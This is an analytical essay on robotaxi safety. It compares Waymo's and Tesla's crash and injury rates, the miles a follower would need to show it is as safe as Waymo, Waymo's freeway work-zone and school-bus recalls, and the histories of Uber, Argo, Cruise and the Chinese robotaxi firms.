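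Federal crash reports rarely include delays to emergency vehicles. The Verge Today's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (2026) describes a Waymo that blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in March. A car that stops whenever it is unsure could therefore have a low crash rate and still endanger people who are waiting for help.

### Tesla's driverless miles and crash reports

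Tesla announced in July 2026 that its robotaxis had driven 380,000 unsupervised miles without a "notable" incident (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). If "notable" includes every injury crash, the rule of three puts the upper limit on their injury crash rate at about 7.9 per million miles, twice the human benchmark of 3.77. A fleet that crashed exactly as often as the benchmark driver would have had a 24% chance of the same clean record. Tesla would have needed about 800,000 miles without an injury crash to show that its cars did better than the benchmark.

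In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, from a newsletter critical of Tesla, Motorhead (2026) counted 24 crashes of driverless Teslas in the reports to NHTSA: three a month from May to July, nine in August and six in September. Tesla had reported another 19 crashes of robotaxis with a safety monitor on board.

Motorhead puts Tesla's driverless mileage at nearly 2 million by the end of September, which gives about 12 reported crashes per million miles. In California, Waymo reported about six collisions of any severity per million miles in the third quarter. This suggests that Tesla's cars crash more often, but the companies operate in different cities and the figures come from different agencies. Police records of human crashes are a worse comparison because people don't usually call the police after minor contact, such as touching a parked car at walking pace.

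Tesla's injury record looks better than its total crash record. Motorhead mentions one driverless injury crash, in September. It may be the crash described in The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*, in which a car in Dallas drove over a pothole at about 29 mph and a passenger later reported seeking medical care. If that was the only injury crash in 2 million miles, the rate is 0.5 per million miles, with an upper limit of about 2.4. Both would be below the human benchmark of 3.25 that Waymo uses for Austin. This is modest evidence that Tesla's driverless cars injure people less often than human drivers do, despite the newsletter's title. But a fleet as safe as Waymo's could easily have produced this record, and so could a fleet with three times Waymo's injury rate.

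In five of Tesla's robotaxi crashes, a remote operator was driving. Lambert (2026) describes two from August in *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows*. In Dallas, an operator touched a parked SUV at 0.4 mph while trying to ease a car out from between it and a concrete mixer. In Austin, another operator hit a dumpster in an alley at about 1 mph. In July 2025, an operator in Austin drove a car over a kerb and into a metal fence at 8 mph.

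Lambert points out that every remote takeover in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision, but a takeover without a collision produces no crash report. Nobody outside Tesla knows how many times its operators took over, so the five crashes don't give a failure rate for remote driving. The crashes show that Tesla's cars sometimes needed a human driver in tight spaces. Motorhead found no remote driver in more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox, which is consistent with the companies' statements that their remote staff can't drive the cars.

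Tesla's Cybercab had eight crashes in its first two months of service, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*, from the Turkish technology site Webtekno, reports that only four of the eight occurred in driverless robotaxi service, at no more than about 5 mph, and that the two crashes with reported injuries happened in high-speed tests with a test driver on board. Neither count can be turned into a crash rate without the Cybercab's mileage.

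NHTSA is also considering a petitioner's allegation that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the posted speed limit in active school zones. The petition, DP26010, which NHTSA (2026) opened on October 9, includes links to three videos and covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles. The agency lists no crashes or injuries and has not yet decided whether to grant the request for an investigation. If the allegation is true, a year of crash reports might not reveal the fault, because most speeding cars don't hit anyone.

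### Testing for parity with the leader

A follower can show statistically that its failure rate is no more than a stated margin worse than Waymo's, but it can't prove that the two rates are exactly equal. Kalra and Paddock mention testing against such a margin, which statisticians call a non-inferiority test, as a way to reduce the miles needed.

Suppose the margin is 1.5 times Waymo's rate. Let μ be the number of crashes the follower would have, on average, if its rate equalled Waymo's. A follower at the margin would have 1.5μ. Chance makes these counts vary by about √μ and √(1.5μ). The test needs enough miles to separate the two cases, so that a follower at the margin passes only 5% of the time while one that really matches Waymo passes 80% of the time. That requires

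0.5μ = 1.645 × √(1.5μ) + 0.84 × √μ,

which gives a μ of about 33. At 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, Waymo takes about 49 million miles to have 33. A follower that drove the same distance would pass if it had 37 injury crashes or fewer.

The table shows how the distance depends on the margin, for a follower whose true rate equals Waymo's.

| What the follower wants to rule out | Injury crashes it would expect | Miles needed |
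|---|---|---|
| Being no better than human drivers | about 1 | 1.3 million |
| Having twice Waymo's rate | 10 | 15 million |
| Having 1.5 times Waymo's rate | 33 | 49 million |
| Having 1.2 times Waymo's rate | 175 | 260 million |

A very good follower can therefore show quite soon that it causes fewer injuries than human drivers do, but it must drive almost 40 times as many miles to show that its injury rate is within 50% of Waymo's. To show that its rate is within 20%, it would have to drive nearly as many miles as Waymo had by June 2026.

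Waymo's fleet drives 49 million miles in about three months. Tesla would take 88 weeks at its best weekly rate up to late October, and a newcomer with 50 cars, each driving 100 miles a day, would take about 27 years. These figures don't account for the uncertainty in Waymo's crash rate, which is based on 183 crashes. A test that did would need roughly 25% more miles.

A follower can't practically show that it matches Waymo on serious crashes. Waymo had about three in 271.3 million miles, so a follower would need about 3 billion miles to expect 33, which is nearly 15 years of driving at Waymo's present pace. Three crashes are consistent with a true rate between about a fifth and three times the observed rate, so the distance needed could be from 1 billion to 14 billion miles.

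For years to come, nobody will be able to show from driving data that Tesla or any other company matches Waymo on the crashes that matter most. A company could fully copy Waymo's reliability and be unable to prove it, or fall well short and go a long time without being found out.

### What can spoil the comparison

Even with enough miles, the two companies may have driven in different conditions. Waymo found that human drivers on surface streets in Memphis were in fatal crashes 8.4 times as often as those in Boston, and that surface streets had 2.3 times the fatal crash rate of freeways. Dividing each company's crash rate by the human rate for the same streets and hours can remove only part of this problem, because what is hard for people may be easy for a self-driving car, and vice versa.

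Even in Austin, where Waymo and Tesla both drive many miles, showing that Tesla is as safe as Waymo would take about 63 million miles at Waymo's Austin rate of 0.52 injury crashes per million miles. Tesla would need almost three years to drive that far at its October pace there. Waymo's rate is based on only about 11 crashes.

When a safety monitor can stop the car, the crash rate measures how safely the monitor and the car drive together, and is weak evidence of how the car would have done alone. Tesla's 19 robotaxi crashes with monitors on board therefore can't be added to its 24 driverless ones to get a larger sample.

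Adding supervised miles to driverless ones is even more misleading. Tesla's 10 million "autonomous" miles very probably include supervised driving, and dividing the 24 driverless crashes by that total gives 2.4 crashes per million miles instead of 12. Tesla's customers have driven billions more miles with its supervised system, which the company says has far fewer major collisions than human drivers. But those miles were mostly on highways, and a human driver was responsible for all of them.

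Some companies report miles between human interventions instead of crashes. This number depends partly on the supervisor, since a nervous one takes over more often than a relaxed one, and partly on which interventions the company decides to count. It is useful for tracking one company's progress if its rules stay the same, but not for comparing companies.

Software updates also make the early miles weaker evidence about the current cars. Waymo combines the data from all its software versions because splitting it by version would leave too few crashes in each group.

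Subtracting one quarter's page from the next still gives a rough idea of the latest version's crash rate. The Waymo page for March 2026 implies about 156 injury crashes over 220.6 million miles, so the fleet had around 27 in the following 50.7 million. That is about 0.5 per million miles, compared with 0.7 before, a change small enough to be due to chance. An earlier study, *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues), reported 0.41 per million over the first 7.14 million miles, but that rate came from about three crashes. The rate a follower is trying to match changes over time, and nobody can yet tell whether it is rising or falling.

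Finally, outsiders need to know what happened in each crash. Tesla withheld its descriptions of robotaxi crashes until May 2026. Two of the five crashes with remote operators can be identified only from those descriptions, because Tesla had not marked a remote operator in the driver-type field. Federal files on Tesla's driver assistance are also redacted, and Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, question how much the public can learn from them.

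### Evidence that arrives sooner

Counting minor crashes gives a faster test. A rival that had six collisions of any severity per million miles would need to drive only about 5.5 million miles to expect 33 of them, which Tesla could do in ten weeks at its best rate. But a fleet can match Waymo on minor collisions and still be worse at avoiding serious crashes. Waymo has about nine collisions of any kind for every injury crash and more than 500 for every serious one, and nobody knows whether another design would have the same proportions. Of the collisions Waymo reported to NHTSA, 41% changed the vehicles' speed by less than 1 mph, and a test based on those would mostly measure how well a car judges small gaps.

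Near misses, such as a car passing half a metre from a pedestrian at 30 mph, are more common still and can be closer to the events that matter. To compare companies, an outside body would have to define a near miss and apply the definition to every fleet's raw data. Accelerated testing in simulation can add estimates for known dangers, though the earlier doubts about realism still apply.

One advantage of insurance claims is that someone outside the company decides whether to pay them. In a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re that covered more than 25 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. Compared with drivers of recent car models, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so newer vehicles explain little of Waymo's advantage. Claims also reflect who was to blame, unlike crash counts. However, claims data arrive late because people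 can take months to file and settle claims.

Another method is to replay human crashes in simulation. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with Waymo's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. A rival can run the same test without any driverless miles. But the test covers only situations that led to fatal crashes, and a self-driving car may also crash in ways that no human driver would.

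Before the first driverless ride, a developer can bring all of this together in a safety case, which lists the possible dangers, sets a limit for each and gives evidence that the car stays within it. The list may be incomplete, however. Waymo argues that its crash record validates its process for approving new software. That record is an advantage over a follower, whose reviewers may be just as competent but have not yet been proved right or wrong.

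Kalra and Paddock recommended pilot schemes and rules that change as evidence comes in. A regulator taking this advice could let a follower with a convincing safety case start with 50 cars. If the cars were as safe as Waymo's, the follower would probably be able to show within nine months that they injured fewer people than human drivers do, and the regulator could then allow more of them. With only 50 cars, the follower would still need decades to show that its cars were as safe as Waymo's, so it would have to enter the market long before anyone could know whether it had caught up.

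## What Waymo's failures show about how far reliability carries over

Waymo earned its safety record mostly on city streets, and the human benchmark it uses excludes freeways. When it opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, it began to test whether reliability in one operating domain carries over to another. The more it carries over, the further ahead of its followers the leader will be when it enters each new domain.

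### The freeway rides

Waymo first offered freeway rides in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area, then in Miami and Austin. Police1 described how a Bay Area passenger could ride 45 miles down US 101 from San Francisco to San Jose's airport. By November 2026, freeway rides were available in five of Waymo's 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

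NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed, says that on April 11, 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone, and that five more did the same on April 19. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it tracked closures. On May 18, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered lanes with active construction. Waymo stopped its freeway rides the next day, and in June it recalled all 3,871 cars that could use freeways without a driver.

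Waymo carried out the recall as a software update, which it installed between June 16 and June 29. The new version was better at recognising work zones, gave them more weight relative to other freeway hazards, and slowed the car when it might be inside one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and gave its remote staff more ways to help. Cars began returning to freeways on June 25. *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reported the wider return on July 29.

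By October, Waymo's cars were entering closed lanes again. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that a later Waymo filing lists eight such incidents between October 1 and November 6. On November 5, three cars drove into a closure on US 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, moving briefly onto the shoulder before police blocked it. Three more closed-lane incidents followed on November 9.

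Starting November 11, California's motor vehicle department barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. The department said, as quoted by Popa, that the cars kept entering active work zones despite the earlier restriction and fixes. Waymo then paused freeway rides in every market, though it still tests on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

On November 19, Waymo filed two more recalls, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and the other concerns intersections where a person directs traffic. Rivers puts each at 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet. At the end of November, Waymo was still working on a fix for closed lanes and had removed freeways from the operating domain in the meantime. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series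 Of Incidents*, the department wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, and has given no timeline.

Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", while the department called them "recurring". Both descriptions have some basis. The filings list at least 24 entries between April 11 and November 9. At its spring pace, the fleet would have driven about 118 million miles in that time, or about 5 million miles per entry, though the rate per freeway mile must be much higher. But the entries were not independent, because cars running the same software tend to make the same mistake when they meet the same closure. If the eight autumn incidents include the three cars on US 101, 18 of the 24 entries happened on four days.

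### Why work zones are difficult

Waymo's cars carry a detailed map of the lanes. In a work zone that map is temporarily wrong because cones and signs mark a different layout, sometimes for a single night. The car has to notice the conflict and follow the cones. Ghosh and colleagues' tests of driving planners in work zones showed that recognising the cones is only part of this task.

Other instructions come from people. In a traffic break, patrol cars hold back all the traffic behind them, often so a crew can clear something from the road ahead. There may be no cones or signs, and a planner may find a clear path on the shoulder. Human drivers stay back because they understand what the officers are doing.

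Driving mistakes are more dangerous near workers on foot, because the workers may stand a few metres from moving traffic and rely on drivers to stay out of the closed lane.

Freeway speed also makes a Waymo's usual fallback much less useful. When its software can't determine what to do on a city street, the car can stop and request help, and some of its reliability there depends on this. At 65 mph, it travels 29 metres a second, so it would cover 145 metres while waiting five seconds for an answer. Stopping in a freeway lane is dangerous because the traffic behind may not stop in time.

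According to the recall filing, the cars had entered work zones partly because they were "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". The filing doesn't name the hazards, but a rule that is sensible almost everywhere, such as moving away from a slow vehicle, could send a car through a gap in the cones.

### Why the June fix did not hold

The June filing describes what Waymo changed but not how it tested the changes, so outsiders can't tell exactly why the changes failed. One possible reason is that Waymo's engineers had only a handful of different work zones to learn from, since the 13 entries in spring took place on only three days. Software that handled all of those zones could still fail at the next unfamiliar layout, as in Koopman's example of a car that faces 100,000 kinds of surprise.

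The wording of the recalls fits this explanation. The June recall was about construction zones, while the November one is about a broader category, closed freeway lanes in unusual circumstances. Better tracking of planned closures also can't help with closures that police make on the spot.

Road tests would probably have missed the remaining fault. The whole fleet had eight incidents in the 37 days to November 6, or one every 4.6 days. A test fleet that did 5% as much freeway driving, with cars just as likely to make the mistake, would have one such incident about every 93 days. It would have a 69% chance of getting through the 34 days from June 25 to July 29 without any. Because the incidents came in clusters, the chance of a test with no incidents would be even higher.

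Waymo can run far more work zones in simulation, but only with the layouts it thinks to include. Its onboard check can't stop a car from entering a closed lane if the rest of the system wrongly identifies the lane as open.

### School buses, flooded roads and hand signals

Waymo designs its cars not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 it released software that changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), some cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus then classified themselves as blocking it or another priority vehicle, so they drove on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.

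In the first known case, on September 22, a car slowed to 5 mph and then went past the bus. Waymo found it through its own monitoring. Police then issued 12 citations between September 25 and November 14. The feature that kept cars from blocking buses predated the August release, but it caused this behaviour only when combined with the new predictions. In this case, reliability did not carry over from one software version to the next, even on streets where the cars already operated.

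Waymo finished installing a correction on November 17, 2025, and recalled 3,067 cars. A year later, NHTSA began examining whether the correction had worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that most of the incidents known to the agency happened after Waymo finished installing it.

That may be less bad than it sounds, because the period after the fix was much longer than the period before it. The update was finished about eight weeks after the first known case, and NHTSA's query came about 51 weeks after that. If 60% of the incidents came in the later period, the number per week fell by about three-quarters, even though the fleet was growing. The fix may therefore have worked for most cases but not all, although school holidays would account for some of the fall. Federal investigators also identified another cause for at least one violation, the remote agent's incorrect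 advice.

The flooding recall followed a single event on April 20, 2026, when an empty Waymo came to an impassable flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected the water, slowed and kept going. That day, Waymo began keeping its cars off faster roads at times and places where flooding was more likely. It recalled 3,791 cars, and in May it was still developing a permanent fix.

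This restriction can prevent further incidents without making the car any better at handling floods, so even a long incident-free period would be weak evidence that Waymo had solved the problem.

The second November recall covers cars that did not stay stopped for police hand signals. Waymo had already updated the software when it filed the recall, but it is too early to know whether the update will prevent further failures.

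| Failure | What triggered it | Reported cases | Waymo's response | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entering freeway work zones | Closed ramps and lanes that the car missed or gave too little weight | 13, April–May 2026 | New software and better tracking of closures | 11 more closed-lane incidents, October–November |
| Passing stopped school buses | Car decided it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle | 12 citations, September–November 2025 | New software | More violations; NHTSA is investigating |
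| Driving into flood water | Deep water on a faster road | 1, April 2026 | Limits on where and when cars drive | Permanent fix still in development in May |

In the flood and in many of the school-bus cases, the car detected what mattered and then made the wrong decision. The hand-signal fault looks similar, since the cars stopped at first. Lidar and better cameras would not have prevented these mistakes, so Waymo's better sensors help less here than in avoiding a pedestrian in a dust storm. A follower with cheaper sensors could handle school buses as well as Waymo if its software made better decisions.

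### What did carry over

Waymo has taken its driving to many new cities. CBS News listed five cities with driverless rides around November 2025, and a year later the company had 13 operating areas. Getting permits sometimes took longer than preparing to drive in a new area. On November 21, 2025, the motor vehicle department approved an expansion that included San Diego (Waymo, *Advice Letter 0004*), but the utilities regulator's approval did not take effect until August 14, 2026, almost nine months later (CPUC, 2026).

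Waymo's crash data from five areas is better evidence of whether its safety carries over than how quickly it opens new cities. Across those areas, its injury crash rate varies much less than the human rate, as we would expect if its ability to avoid crashes carried over from city to city. But Waymo chose the five areas, and none has harsh winters. The comparison also leaves out the newer cities, most of which probably haven't had enough driving to show whether the pattern holds.

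The driving system has also moved to a different vehicle. Waymo announced in 2026 that its sixth-generation system would start driving without a human driver in the Ojai, a new robotaxi, with employees and their guests as the first riders. The system has new lidar and radar, and fewer than half as many cameras as the previous one, at higher resolution. A network trained on one set of sensors can do badly with another, so reaching driverless operation after this change is a substantial result. It also took further engineering and testing, as the specialists aboard the Ioniq 5 show.

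Faults can carry over to new hardware too. The flooding recall and the two November recalls all cover both the fifth and sixth generations. Sharing one driving system between vehicles lets Waymo reuse what works, but any mistake in the shared software can affect every model.

The evidence on weather is weakest. Waymo says its new radar performs better in rain and snow, its cameras can clean themselves, and the system will let it expand to places with extreme winter weather, but its announcement gives no failure rates for these conditions. Seeing through heavy rain is also not enough if the car detects water and drives into it anyway. Until Waymo or a regulator publishes results from a full winter of driverless service in a snowy city, nobody outside the company can say how much of its reliability carries over to snow.

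### Whether the failures widen or narrow the gap

Waymo can have a low injury rate and still break rules repeatedly. The company reported no collisions in any of the closed-lane or school-bus cases. Avoiding a collision depends mostly on the positions and speeds of nearby objects, which behave in much the same way in every city. A car that is excellent at this can still be unreliable at obeying road closures or officers, because that depends on noticing that the usual rules have changed.

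However, the absence of collisions is only somewhat reassuring. After 24 entries into closed lanes without a collision, the chance of one per entry could still be as high as about 12%, even if the entries were independent. A worker struck at freeway speed would probably die, but one such crash would raise the number of serious crashes in Waymo's record only from three to four. The crash statistics would therefore barely reflect a danger that California considers imminent.

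One reading of the failures is that the followers still have far to go. Waymo had driven about 200 million driverless miles before the first work-zone entries, and it still hadn't dealt with closed lanes. A smaller company might not know it had the problem. Waymo's fleet had 13 entries in its first six months of public freeway rides. If the number of entries is proportional to the number of cars, a fleet of 100 would have had one about every 18 months. Such a company could truthfully report a clean record for a year and then start having entries as it grew.

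Waymo also has an organisation that finds and responds to such faults. Its staff noticed the first school-bus case before police issued any citations for the fault, and they restricted driving on the day of the flood and the day after the May incidents. But it let cars stay on freeways after November 6, and three days later cars entered closed lanes again.

Waymo's unfinished work may instead mean that its lead is smaller than its mileage suggests. Its 200 million miles, mostly on city streets, did not prepare it well enough for freeway work zones. It has offered public freeway rides for only about ten months in total, and it is now testing there with humans behind the wheel, as a newcomer would. Its filings also give followers a list of faults to test for. A rival can put its own car behind a simulated school bus and check whether its software treats the car as being in the way, without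 having to discover the problem on the road first.

That reading still needs evidence that followers do better in the same situations, because Waymo's failures show only that the leader has unsolved problems. If its allegation is true, a petition pending at NHTSA about Teslas in school zones suggests that Waymo is not the only company whose cars struggle with rules that apply only at certain times.

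I think the first reading fits city streets, where Waymo has a long record and a low injury rate that followers have yet to match. The second fits freeways and snow, where Waymo has achieved much less with the miles it has driven. If a follower learned to handle work zones first, it could sell freeway rides to the airport before Waymo resumed them, even if its cars crashed more often in the city.

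## How long it has taken other companies to follow

Waymo first sold driverless rides to the general public in October 2020, almost twelve years after Google started the project. Six more companies have sold driverless rides since, while others with billions of dollars in funding have closed or sold their programmes. If the capability were easy to copy, later companies should have needed much less time than Waymo, because they could hire its engineers, read its papers and know that a driverless service was possible.

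### From demonstration to paid rides

In the table, a demonstration is the first time a company showed outsiders its car driving itself, in person or on video. Paid driverless service means rides sold to the public with no employee in the car. An asterisk marks a figure based on the company's own report, and a dash marks a missing entry.

| Company | Start | Demonstration | First driverless trip on public roads | First paid driverless service | Years from demonstration to paid service | Latest scale |
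|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 2009 | 2010 | 2015 | October 2020 | 10 | 271.3 million driverless miles, June 2026* |
| Cruise | 2013 | 2014 | 2020 | June 2022 | 8 | Closed, after about 5 million driverless miles* |
| Baidu Apollo Go | 2013 | 2015 | By 2022 | August 2022 | 7 | About 150 million driverless miles, August 2026* |
| Tesla | About 2014 | 2016 | June 2025 (empty car) | January 2026 | 9 | 1 million driverless miles, September 2026* |
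| Zoox | 2014 | 2018 | 2023 | August 2026 | 8 | – |
| Pony.ai | 2016 | 2018 | 2021 | 2023 | 5 | 2,768 robotaxis, September 2026* |
| WeRide | 2017 | 2018 | 2020* | November 2025 in Abu Dhabi, perhaps earlier in China | 7 | Over 1,800 vehicles, July 2026* |
| Nuro | 2016 | 2018 | 2018 (goods only) | No passengers by August 2026 | Over 8 so far | – |
| Wayve | 2017 | 2018 | – | None by August 2026 | About 8 so far | – |

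Nine companies are too few to establish whether later ones reach paid service faster. The four that gave a demonstration by 2016 took 8.5 years on average, compared with 6.7 for Zoox, Pony.ai and WeRide, which gave theirs in 2018. The second average leaves out Nuro and Wayve, which also gave demonstrations in 2018 but have not yet reached paid service. With them included, the median for the 2018 group is about eight years, only slightly less than the earlier group's average. Pony.ai took five years, which shows that a follower can be quick.

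The starting dates are also partly a matter of choice. Baidu began its research in 2013, but FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) dates the Apollo Go platform to August 2021. Baidu reached paid driverless service nine years after it began the research and one year after the platform started. Google's 2009 start leaves out the years its first engineers had already spent on desert and city races for robot cars. Tesla's 2016 demonstration was a video, and Ashok Elluswamy later testified that it showed what Tesla hoped to build, not what customers' cars could do.

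Counting from Waymo's launch avoids some of these problems. Cruise and Apollo Go began selling driverless rides less than two years after Waymo, and Pony.ai less than three. WeRide, Tesla and Zoox took between five and six years. Musk estimated that Tesla's rivals would need five or six years to put pressure on it, which is close to the time Tesla took to follow Waymo.

Even this measure can't separate the benefit of following Waymo from the benefit of better tools. Cheaper lidar, faster chips and transformers became available to Waymo and its followers at about the same time. Cruise and Baidu had also been working for years before Waymo launched its service, so they were developing the technology alongside Waymo more than copying it.

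### Uber and the files from Google

Uber started its self-driving unit in Pittsburgh in early 2015 by hiring about 40 people from Carnegie Mellon University's robotics centre. By September 2016 it was offering the public rides with staff behind the wheel. It had also just bought Otto, a self-driving truck start-up co-founded by Anthony Levandowski, who had worked on lidar at Google until January 2016.

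Waymo sued Uber in February 2017. It alleged that in December 2015 Levandowski had downloaded more than 14,000 confidential files (9.7 gigabytes), including designs for lidar circuit boards. Waymo had become suspicious when a supplier accidentally copied it on an email with a drawing of an Uber circuit board that resembled Waymo's. Uber denied using the files and fired Levandowski in May 2017.

The companies settled in February 2018, in the first week of the trial. Uber gave Waymo 0.34% of its shares, then worth about $245 million, and promised not to use Waymo's confidential information in its hardware or software. Khosrowshahi, who had joined Uber after the events, said he did not believe any trade secrets had reached the company. In 2019, though, Uber told investors that an independent expert had made adverse findings about some functions in its self-driving software, and that it might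 have to pay for a licence or change the design.

Prosecutors charged Levandowski with 33 counts of stealing or trying to steal trade secrets. In 2020 he pleaded guilty to one count, which concerned a document that tracked the Google project's goals, weekly progress and technical obstacles. A judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison, but President Trump pardoned him in January 2021, before he served any of it.

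The Levandowski case is the closest test we have of whether copying a leader's files helps a competitor, but it is weak evidence. The criminal case established that Levandowski took confidential material, but no court decided whether Uber used it or gained anything from it. Most of the technical files that Waymo described dated from 2015 and concerned lidar hardware, not the driving software. Uber employed Levandowski for less than a year. Waymo's current model, simulator and crash records would be far more useful to a competitor, but we can't tell from this case how far they would get one.

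Uber's driving remained far behind Waymo's. In March 2018 the *New York Times* reported that Uber was struggling to meet a target of 13 miles per human intervention in Arizona, while Waymo reported about 5,600 miles per intervention in California. The companies counted interventions differently and drove in different places, but the gap of more than 400 times is too large for those differences to explain fully.

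### The death in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, five weeks after the settlement, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a wide road. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 110 metres away. The car was travelling at 43 mph, and hard braking from that speed would stop it in about 30 metres.

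The software then switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time it changed the label, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was moving into the car's path. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. When the software finally detected the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had added to prevent needless braking. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during self-driving.

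The operator in the car was supposed to compensate for these problems but was watching a television programme on a phone. Uber had earlier cut the crew from two people to one. The board named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor. Uber had no safety division or formal safety plan, and it did not properly check whether its operators were paying attention.

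The failures were in tracking, the decision to delay braking and the supervision of test drivers, and better lidar designs would not have fixed any of them. Waymo's "ten lessons" and safety reviews also treat these as separate parts of the job.

Uber stopped testing for nine months and never opened a driverless service. In December 2020 it handed its self-driving unit to Aurora, invested $400 million in Aurora and received a stake of about 26%. *The Information* had estimated Uber's spending on the unit at $2.5 billion. Khosrowshahi, who decided to give up the unit after Uber failed to solve self-driving, now says that several suppliers have solved it.

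### Argo AI ran out of backers

Argo AI is the hardest of the failures to learn from, because it closed without a disaster. Bryan Salesky and Peter Rander founded it in late 2016, after working on self-driving cars at Google and Uber respectively. Ford promised it $1 billion over five years, and Volkswagen later added $2.6 billion in cash and assets. In May 2022 Argo began running cars in Miami and Austin with nobody behind the wheel, carrying only its own employees.

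Five months later Ford and Volkswagen withdrew from Argo, and it shut down. Ford wrote off $2.7 billion. Its chief executive, Jim Farley, said that profitable driverless cars at scale were a long way off and that Ford did not need to develop the technology itself. Ford moved its money to driver assistance, which it could sell sooner.

Argo therefore had no owner willing to fund it until it had a service. It may also have been unreliable, but it drove too little without a human for anyone to know. The timing is a reason to be cautious about counting it as a technical failure. Argo closed just under six years after it started, and Uber sold its unit after a similar time. Pony.ai, the fastest company in the table to reach paid driverless service, took about six and a half years.

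### Cruise had a service and lost it

Cruise seemed to be the follower that had caught up. It started in San Francisco in 2013, and General Motors bought it in 2016. It opened paid driverless service in June 2022. In August 2023 California allowed it to sell rides across San Francisco at all hours, and by that autumn its cars had driven about 5 million miles without a driver.

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but ran over her before stopping. Its software detected the collision but misclassified it as a side impact. The car was designed to clear the lane after a side impact, so it pulled towards the kerb and dragged the woman about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

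Almost any driver might have hit her, but the second movement was Cruise's own error. A person would have known that somebody was under the car. The Cruise car misread the situation, so a usually sensible rule (don't block traffic) led it to do something dangerous. Some of Waymo's later failures also happened because a car followed a usually sensible rule in a situation it had misread.

Cruise's first written report to NHTSA left out the dragging. Cruise said it had tried to show officials the full video, but a law firm it hired found that connection problems had interrupted playback and that staff did not point out what the officials were missing. California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, saying the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented them. Two days later, Cruise stopped all driverless operation, and its chief executive resigned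 in November. In 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

Cruise fixed its software quickly. In early November 2023 it recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a collision, but it never again carried the public without a driver. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis after spending more than $10 billion, citing the time and money needed to scale up and growing competition. It moved the engineers to driver assistance. Together, Uber's self-driving unit, Argo and Cruise spent or had commitments for about $16 billion, as much as Waymo raised in a single round in February 2026.

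Cruise's one serious crash in 5 million miles suggests that it was less reliable than Waymo, and not only less lucky and less honest, though one crash is very little to go on. At Waymo's present rate of about three serious crashes in 271.3 million miles, a fleet would have about a 5% chance of at least one in 5 million miles. At the human crash rate Waymo uses as its benchmark, the chance would be 65%, so Cruise's record doesn't show that it was more dangerous than human drivers.

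How often Cruise's cars needed help is better evidence. The *New York Times* reported in November 2023 that Cruise's staff intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles and that the company employed about 1.5 operations workers per car. Waymo's remote team now helps a stopped car about once every 200 miles in California. The two figures don't count the same things, and Waymo has had three more years to improve. Still, Cruise seems to have opened a service that felt like Waymo's to passengers while its cars were much less reliable and depended heavily on remote staff.

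### The Chinese companies as followers

Baidu's Apollo Go, Pony.ai and WeRide are the best evidence that followers can succeed. They started four to eight years after Google, built their own systems and now run large fleets. People moved between them, as they did between American companies. James Peng and Lou Tiancheng left Baidu to found Pony.ai, and WeRide's founder, Tony Han, had been a chief scientist at Baidu.

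Apollo Go grew fastest in 2025. According to TechNode (2025), it had completed 11 million rides by May and had more than 1,000 fully driverless vehicles. China Daily reported that it gave 3.1 million fully driverless rides in the third quarter, three times as many as a year earlier. Its weekly rides peaked at over 300,000 in the fourth quarter, according to a Hong Kong filing by Baidu. Waymo, by comparison, was giving about 400,000 rides a week in February 2026.

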